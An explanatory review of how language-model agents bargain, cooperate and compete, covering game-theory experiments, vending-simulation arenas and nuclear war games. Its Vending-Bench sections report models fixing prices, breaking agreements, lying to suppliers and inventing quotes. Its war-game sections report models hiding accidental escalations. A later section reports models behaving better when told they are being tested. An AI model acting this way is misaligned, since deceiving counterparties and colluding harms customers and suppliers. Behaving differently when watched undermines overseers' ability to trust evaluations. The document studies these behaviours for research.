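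The agent would find it hard to learn from this mistake, because its own message made the false assumption true and the final price was exactly what it predicted. Leaving Friday out of the message would not have been enough, since an offer of $850 is more than an ordinary buyer would pay and would still suggest that the buyer is under pressure.

The same error could go unnoticed in a simulation where one model writes both the buyer and the seller. The buyer's Friday deadline is in the model's context when it writes the seller's lines, so the seller might hold out for $900 from the start. A researcher might then conclude that a deadline costs buyers $200 even if they keep it secret.

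One remedy is for the harness to compile a list of what each side has told the other and show it to the agent before every offer. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar written log of what both sides know. Friday would not be on the list, which would give the agent a reason to start lower. The list cannot include what the seller has learned elsewhere, perhaps from the repairer who failed to fix the old oven. But because the agent can raise a low offer later and cannot make the seller forget about Friday, opening low is usually safer when it is unsure what the seller knows.

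## Bargaining, cooperation and competition

A buyer who knows what the seller knows still has to choose an offer, and the result also depends on what the seller chooses. Game theory treats such situations as games and lists what each side receives for every combination of choices. Researchers often test language models on the smallest games, because a program can score every move and the best reply to a given opponent is easy to calculate.

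### A shared van and a shared stall

Suppose two bakeries share a delivery van. Each can help look after it (cooperate) or leave the work to the other (defect). The first number in each cell is this bakery's payoff and the second is the other's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This bakery cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| This bakery defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each bakery earns more by defecting, whatever the other does: 10 instead of 8 if the other cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each earns 5 when it could have earned 8.

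Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that the two will play another, and suppose that the other bakery cooperates until the first defection and never again after it. Steady cooperation earns 8 a round, while defecting earns 10 once and 5 from then on. Cooperation is at least as good if

8 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is 0.4 or more. If both bakeries know which round is the last, however, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the argument runs back to the first.

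The bakeries could also rent a market stall together. One prefers Saturdays, the other prefers Sundays, and neither earns anything there alone.

| | Other picks Saturday | Other picks Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| This bakery picks Saturday | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| This bakery picks Sunday | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Game theorists call this coordination game the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If the bakeries take turns, each earns 8.5 on average. A bakery that insists on Saturday while the other alternates earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.

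*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in many repeated two-player games, against each other and against simple fixed strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and badly in games that require coordination. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but it used models available in 2023.

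In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every round after the other player had defected once. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the other player behaves afterwards. Permanent defection earns GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8 if the other player keeps cooperating regardless. But if the other player copies GPT-4's previous move, both end up defecting and GPT-4 earns 5 points a round, when it could have earned 8 by forgiving the defection.

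GPT-4 failed more clearly in the Battle of the Sexes. It kept choosing the option it preferred while its partner alternated, even though after a few rounds it could correctly predict the partner's next move. It began to take turns when prompted to make that prediction before each choice. Later models were helped in a similar way by reminders of what Mary knew in the story about the mouldy chips.

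Some later models coordinate without such help. By the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly. High coordination doesn't mean that a model bargains well, though, since two players also coordinate perfectly if one always gives in.

### One ton too many

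With more than two players, the harm from each selfish choice is spread so thinly that it is easy to overlook. Piatti, Jin and colleagues studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five simulated fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit:

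next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

The group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the next month's stock. Suppose one fisher takes 11. The lake then recovers only to 98 tons, and the group can catch no more than 48 the following month if the stock is to recover fully. If all five share that cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The greedy fisher has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the group has gained 1 and lost 2.

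If all five reason this way, the lake recovers to only 90 tons. To bring it back to 100, they can catch only 40 the next month, so each loses 2 tons for the 1 gained. If each instead keeps trying to catch 11 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30, and the fishers empty the lake in the fourth month, having caught 39 tons each. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 over the year.

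Most models in GovSim depleted their shared resource, and even the best one sustained it for the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents took less when they could talk to each other, and also when the prompt spelled out what would happen if everybody caught the same amount. The effect of the prompt suggests that the agents had often failed to work out the consequences of their catch, which is a failure of reasoning. An agent that had already done the calculation and decided to overfish anyway would have learned nothing from the prompt. The models tested date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 can easily do this calculation.

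An agent in the fishing simulation can also empty the lake after sound reasoning. If its only goal is its own catch, it gains nothing by leaving fish in the water when it knows that the simulation ends this month, or when it has good reason to expect that the others will take whatever it leaves. A better reasoner would do the same, so the remedy has to change the incentives, for example with a quota and a fine. More reasoning helps only when the agent would have been better off holding back.

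### Models that think longer and give less

In two 2025 experiments with public goods games, models trained to reason contributed less to a common fund than ordinary models did. Suppose four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or put in a pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, so each contribution of 100 returns 50 to every player, including the contributor. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps the points while the other three contribute, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

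Li and Shirado (2025) reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in a game of this kind, while the reasoning model o1 contributed only 20% of the time. If o1's task is to collect points in a single game, keeping its 100 points is not an error, because doing so always leaves it 50 points better off. GPT-4o's choices alone don't show whether it was being generous or repeating the familiar idea that cooperation is good. Neither model is a good stand-in for people, who in such experiments usually give about half of what they have.

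*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) let the agents play repeatedly and choose whether to join an institution whose members could reward and punish each other. The o1 models again struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models kept contributions high. This is better evidence of poor reasoning, because punishment can change what is in a player's own interest. In the four-player example, a fine of more than 50 points makes contributing more profitable than keeping the points. If the other players impose such fines and an agent still keeps its points, it is reasoning as if it were playing a single game without punishment.

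An agent's owner may also want something other than the most points. A bakery that will have the same neighbours for twenty years would probably not want its agent to neglect the van they share just to save a few dollars. If the prompt includes only costs, the agent may be faithfully following an instruction that leaves out most of what the owner cares about.

### Taking the first offer

Markets can avoid some of these problems if buyers compare offers, since a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can go to another. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents search for suitable businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the researchers invented both the customers' wishes and the businesses' offers, they could calculate how much each purchase benefited the customer and compare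 the total with the highest total possible.

The strongest models came close to that optimum only when the search gave them ideal results, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly preferred the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering something better.

Suppose that sellers quote the bakery prices for a sack of flour that are spread evenly between $40 and $60. The first quote is $50 on average. The lowest of n quotes averages

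40 + 20 / (n + 1)

so waiting for three quotes brings the price down to $45. An agent that accepts the first one pays $5 more per sack, and unless the bakery needs flour within the hour, this is simply poor strategy. The damage also spreads to the sellers. When most buyers accept whichever offer comes first, a miller gains more from a faster server than from better flour.

A harness can correct part of this by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. The agent still has to judge the offers, but it no longer sees one before the others arrive.

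### Letting a procedure decide

Economists have designed markets so that nobody has to commit early. In deferred acceptance, one side applies and the other side holds its best application without yet accepting it. Suppose three apprentices apply to three bakeries, North, South and East, which have one place each. Ana and Cem both apply to South, and Ben applies to North. South prefers Cem and rejects Ana, who then applies to North, her second choice. North prefers Ana and rejects Ben, who ends up at East. Ana would rather be at South and Ben would rather be at North, but both bakeries prefer the apprentices they have. Economists call such a result stable, because no apprentice and bakery would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

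If the three had negotiated freely, North might have signed a contract with Ben on the first day, and both Ana and North would have regretted it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation between language-model agents with several matching procedures. The prompts described the setting as a labour market, high-school admissions or nursery places. The procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation did.

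The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. With deferred acceptance, an applicant cannot get a better place by lying about its preferences, a property called strategy-proofness. People often don't see or trust this, and leave out popular choices to try to get a better place.

Another result suggests that the agents did not understand the incentives better than people do. Hoshino and colleagues also tested top trading cycles, in which everyone points to the place they want most and those whose choices form a circle exchange places. This procedure is strategy-proof, whereas a third, which adjusts the outcome of deferred acceptance to make it more efficient, sometimes rewards lying. If the agents had worked out when lying could help them, they should have been more truthful under top trading cycles than under the adjusted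 procedure, but they were not consistently so. They may be truthful largely because a prompt asks for their preferences and they answer. That is convenient for whoever runs the market, but it makes them doubtful stand-ins for parents choosing a school. They may also stop being truthful if their owners tell them to get the best place by any means.

### A price floor of $2.15

Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' year-long vending simulation. Several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money, with no set procedure governing the market. They know that their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine, according to TechFeed. Every agent is prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise its own bank balance. An agent can report a rival to the management for unfair behaviour.

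In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the arena and soon began to coordinate their prices. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 but before long charged $2.14 (Vending Times, 2026).

One cent matters because customers in the arena almost always buy the cheapest product. Suppose that a drink costs the seller $1 and that 90 customers come each day. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and makes $34.50. A machine that drops to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $102.60, a gain of $68.10. If the others match the new price the next day and it stays there, each machine makes $34.20 a day. That is 30 cents less than before, so the undercutter's gain lasts 227 days. But if the truce collapses and the price falls to $1.20, each machine makes $6 a day, and the gain is gone by the third day. Whether undercutting pays therefore depends on how the rivals respond.

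| Model | Final balance | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

The balances come from TechFeed, and the account of the broken agreements comes from Vending Times. Opus 5 came second in the arena. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both give its balance there as $11,182, which would make it the winner, but the Andon Labs leaderboard shows that this is its average from the single-player version.

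The table doesn't show whether agents gained by breaking agreements. Opus 5 broke by far the most and finished slightly behind Sol, but an agent that makes more agreements also has more to break. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 referred to the Sherman Act, the American law against price fixing, in its reasoning about its agreements. It also reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds. Days before the results appeared, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

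Keeping to a fishing limit benefits everyone who depends on the shared lake, but keeping to a price floor benefits sellers at the expense of their customers, who would be better off if the sellers undercut each other. A test that scores agents only on how much they cooperate would therefore give a cartel the highest score.

Models differ widely in how readily they form cartels. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a June 2026 arena contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Andon Labs found that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it every time.

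None of the three models in that September contest colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average balance of $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three averages were higher than Sol's winning balance in July, which suggests that agents can do well without a cartel. But the opponents differed from July's, and nobody has run the September models with and without a price agreement to measure its effect on their balances.

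### Lower earnings without the lies

Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it was dishonest with its suppliers about the prices it paid. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these amounts for months. In another run it was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

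Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the reasoning shows that the model made the number up on purpose. The rule is useful because agents often misremember prices. An agent that quotes $1.00 because the invoice has dropped out of its prompt has lost track of the situation and could just as easily quote too high a price, whereas one that multiplies the invoice price by 0.79 understands the situation and is using that understanding to deceive.

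When Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, its honesty seemed to reduce its earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lies about refunds or attempts to control competitors seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. The model earned much less than its predecessors when it played alone, and it lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the arena.

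The details suggest that Opus 4.8 did worse because of poor management more than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the arena, it priced a Coke well above its rivals' and kept the price up after sales had stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Honesty didn't require any of these choices. However, Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference may be because Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes.

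Too much reasoning may have contributed. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up sooner and the harness condensed the history more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that reasoning less let the model remember more. This would explain the empty machines better than the price of the Coke, which the model defended while it could see that nobody was buying.

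Other models have combined honesty with high earnings. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the arena while quoting real prices and refunding every customer who asked, although it took part in price cartels. GPT-6 Astra, which holds the single-player record, never lied in Andon Labs' tests. Lying is therefore not necessary for doing well, though it may still raise a particular model's profits.

### Playing for an examiner

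A third influence on these results was that Opus 4.8 often recognised it was in a simulation, which affected its reasoning both for and against collusion. Before one price agreement, it noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that no rule prohibited coordination. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". In another case, it declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the ground that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

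An agent that behaves well to avoid a programmed penalty may behave differently where it expects none. One that fixes prices because it concludes that the customers aren't real may be more careful in a real shop. Researchers can't identify these motives from an agent's choices alone, and its written reasons are only partial evidence, since models often leave out what influenced them most.

A more direct method is to change what the model is told about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. The exact figures are tentative, because the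 experiment took only a couple of days and tested a single sentence on two versions of the model. Even so, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to matter when judging such a model by its behaviour in a test.

Evaluation awareness is easier to measure than its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

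In the vending simulations, a model's suspicion that it was in a simulation may have made Fable 5.2 order too little stock when it played alone, as 新智元 describes, and it gave Opus 4.8 an excuse for one cartel and a reason to avoid another. To separate these effects in the arena, Andon Labs could run the same three models with three prompts, one saying that the customers are real, one saying that they are simulated, and one saying neither. If an agent leaves its machine empty with all three prompts, it is managing badly. If it keeps the machine full but lies to suppliers with all three, better reasoning won't stop the lying, and the owner needs to forbid it and check the agent's emails. If it lies only when it believes the suppliers are simulated, its record in the arena is a poor guide to how it would treat a real wholesaler.

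## Simulated war games and the effect of how the game is set up

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated states with nuclear weapons, and in several of these war games the models used the weapons. Military planners and scholars have long run such games with human players, because no war between nuclear powers has shown how leaders would decide in one. A model's moves could come from its own tendencies, its training texts or the rules of the game, and researchers disagree about which matters most.

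### Early games with older models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran war games in which eight nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation wrote out its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences, and the summary was included in the next day's prompts. All five models tested, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that details of the prompts probably affected these results.

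A partial replication supports that warning. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran the peaceful opening with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When the prompt asked each nation to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and no nation took nuclear action. Making the model's word choices less random lowered the score by 48%. The study didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so a lower score doesn't show that they made better decisions.

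*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 107 experts played in 21 teams, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the discussions and choices of simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 8. With so few human teams, however, the comparison could have missed sizeable differences.

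The simulated teams were also clearly more willing than the experts to escalate in the first stage. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when the prompt included the president's orders, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. Members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. The two models were therefore poor at simulating particular people, no matter how close their average choices were to the experts'.

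### A nuclear strike on the last turn

The most detailed of these studies is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played itself once.

In one game, Claude and GPT-5.2 compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after turn 15 gets everything. Each model starts a turn by assessing the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own judgement, and then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces a move, called its signal, and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides decide at the same time and see each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

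GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced for five turns, so Claude forecast another large conventional attack on turn 15, the last turn. But GPT-5.2 was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", so it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude had extrapolated from GPT-5.2's record and given too little weight to how the last turn changed its opponent's situation.

The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions described in words. Payne's program gives each action a number that the models do not see. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting positions is 0 and all-out conventional war is 100. Nuclear signalling starts at 125, limited nuclear use is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Claude had forecast an action rated 80, but GPT-5.2 chose limited nuclear use, so the forecast was off by 370 points.

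The prompt shows each side what the other announced and did over the last five turns. If a side takes a nuclear action that goes far beyond what it announced, the record stays for longer, but its weight falls by about 15% per turn, leaving 20% after ten turns. The program also simulates accidents. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards has a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move learns that the escalation was unintended.

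Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent about one, although the prompt suggested that models consider doing so, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate moves. This was often a reasonable guess, since Claude went further than it had signaled in 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 on the scale, far more often than accidents could explain.

### What the 95 percent counts

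Reports of the study often give a figure of 95%, but for different measures. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games and that 95% of games involved "tactical nuclear use". Each figure represents 20 of the 21 games. The announcement by King's College London, Payne's university, gives only the figure for use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay by Panda and Reddie (2026), gives both but describes the first as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, which happened in all 21.

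The figure for nuclear use may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it covers every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games in which no strike followed, the models still used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

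A share of games is much larger than a share of decisions, however. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, so an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, a strike would occur in

1 − 0.98^31 = 47%

of games. With a 10% chance per decision, the share would be 96%.

This helps to reconcile Payne's result with that of a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question asked for a single decision. In the 76 scenarios about crises, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22%. Arithmetic explains only part of the difference between the studies, because their scenarios also differ and,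 in a long game, one side's escalation can provoke the other's.

### Why no side made a concession

Eight of the 30 actions on Payne's ladder are concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of them in 21 games. The most accommodating move they made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

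A simpler explanation may be that the rules gave the models little to gain by conceding. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but neither side loses points for its dead. A real government might give up a disputed region to save its cities, whereas a side that concedes in this game loses territory and saves nothing that counts towards winning. Conceding might still help if it led the opponent to relent, but the models had little reason to expect that, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The missing concessions are therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning, but they are a reason to doubt that the models act as leaders with cities to lose would.

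### How a deadline reversed the results

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had none. Only the last two columns of the table include games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 85 points |
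| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 149 points |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and did not adjust. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but then forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning before all-out war, and an accident turned that warning into all-out war. Gemini left the danger it had noticed out of its forecast, much as some models in other tests stated what a character knew and then ignored it when predicting the character's actions.

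GPT-5.2's only other all-out war was also an accident. It had announced and then chosen a campaign of several nuclear strikes, but the program raised the action by three steps. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the text. One scenario tells the leaders that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Another mentions the nuclear taboo and adds that "all options must be considered".

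A simpler experiment tests how knowing when the game will end affects the agents. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, lasting peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game had a maximum of ten periods. When the agents did not know this limit, 52 of 80 games ended in war. When the prompt included it, all 80 games did, 60 of them in the first period. Claude Sonnet never attacked when it did not know the limit, but all of its games ended in war when it did.

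The agents often explained this by reasoning backward from the last period, as in the example of the two bakeries that share a van. That reasoning is valid for a player who cares only about the ranking in the prompt. A researcher who mentions the length of a game, perhaps only to explain the format, can therefore cause the war that the game was meant to study. When Chupilkin left the length unknown and let the agents exchange messages, the number of wars fell to 34.

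### Does the model's disposition explain escalation?

Payne looks mainly to the models themselves to explain escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about a threatened alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns. The rules were the same, so the choice of model clearly mattered. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from post-training on people's ratings of its answers, and that only imminent defeat can overcome it.

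Jensen and colleagues also found large differences between models answering identical questions. The share of crisis answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. A model could also be cautious on one measure and hawkish on another. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

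The models also gave inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear recommendations came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. An official who consulted it only once might receive advice to threaten a nuclear strike that it would not have given if asked the same question again.

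### Does the training text explain it?

Panda and Reddie argue that models can be expected to escalate, given the texts available to train them. The classics of nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but do not test it.

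An experiment with different languages offers indirect evidence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game. A launch wins immediately, and the other country cannot retaliate. The prompt says that the leadership expects to win and does not mention civilians. In one version, the country is so far ahead that it will win anyway. With the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs when told to reason in English, but in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In the Japanese runs of the main experiment, the model often mentioned the moral consequences and the millions of lives at stake.

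The model and the rules stayed the same between these runs, so the difference may well reflect how Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons, though it could also come from post-training that works differently in different languages. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language, although they had presumably learned from Japanese texts too. The training text therefore can't explain why models differ so much. The training text also doesn't always lead models to favour force. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios about whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

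### Do the objectives and the menu explain it?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from how the game is set up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first each side also set its own goals, and the two sides demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms, and the game turned nuclear.

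They ran each of the three versions only a few times, and they say this cannot settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in both its goals and its free-form moves, so they don't know which difference explains the peaceful outcomes. Their third version does suggest that models can escalate without a menu that lists nuclear strikes.

Other experiments confirm that the set-up matters, though by varying amounts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose significantly for only three of eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect,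 with an average share across all models of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. This difference need not be an error, because a model standing in for a government should take that government's doctrine into account.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their menu forced the models into choices they would not otherwise make, by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24, each time to propose cooperation with conditions. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled an option already on the menu, and only one involved nuclear weapons. A menu can therefore hide the models' willingness to compromise, but there was no sign in this small check that it greatly exaggerates their use of nuclear weapons.

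The same objective affects models differently. In Touchent's game, where models are instructed to win and a launch guarantees victory, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when its side was about to lose. GPT-5.2 launched every time in all three situations. Most likely, therefore, the objectives and scoring determine whether escalation is rewarded, and the model's training determines how readily it escalates when it is.

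### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of one model in one scenario and varying only the two features they could not separate. Players would either write their own moves or pick from a menu, and would either set their own goals or receive them from the game. They would run the four resulting versions of the game a few hundred times in total.

Suppose researchers run each of the four versions 100 times. If nuclear strikes are common only in the two versions with assigned goals, the goals are responsible. If they are common only in the two with a menu, the menu is responsible. If they are common only in the version with both, neither is enough alone. If they are equally common in all four, the cause is the model or something all four versions share, such as the scenario.

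The experiment would not separate the model's disposition from its training text, because a single model has only one of each. Separating them would require comparing models that learned from similar texts but had different post-training. League and Dawson plan to include several models only in a later study. None of the experiments described here repeats Payne's tournament under the same rules, and all of them used models older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

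### France always invades Russia

A simulated leader may also make a move simply because the historical leader made it. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They compare this to the recitation that Wu and colleagues found after changing the rules of familiar tasks.

Suppose that in one such game France has lost half its army in Spain by 1811 and Russia has become a reliable ally. Invading Russia would then make no sense, but the model might still choose to invade because the date and the names match thousands of accounts in which Napoleon marches on Moscow. A researcher who looked only at games close to the historical record would miss this error and find the simulation very accurate.

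League and Dawson want to find out when models stop reciting history by starting from the exact historical situation and changing it a little more each time. They expect detailed information about the state of the game to make a model less likely to fall back on history. This matters because modern war games usually concern future crises, for which a memorised answer is of little use.

The leaders in Payne's game resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, which raises the same concern about recitation. Payne replies that models reciting the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did. This is a good argument that the models weren't reciting events, but it is less convincing as an argument that they weren't reciting strategic theory, because Payne adapted the game's escalation ladder from the strategist Herman Kahn, whose work describes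 nuclear war as a series of steps.

### A thousand runs of one model

Language models can play a war game hundreds of times in a few hours, which no group of generals could do. Suppose that a model launches a nuclear strike in 30% of its games, while experienced officials in the same position would do so in 5%. The 95% margin of error for a share p measured in n runs is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

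The researcher's estimate is 30% plus or minus 9 percentage points with 100 runs, and plus or minus 3 with 1,000. More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's own rate of 30%, not to the officials' 5%. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. The bias of 25 points remains however many runs there are, and the researcher cannot tell from the runs how much of the 30% is bias.

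Comparing several models can reveal only some biases. If one model launches in 30% of games and another in 8%, at least one does not match the officials, but two models that agree might share the same bias. Detecting a shared bias requires a comparison with something other than a model. Lamparth and colleagues compared their models with 21 teams of experts, whereas Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their 380,000 model answers.

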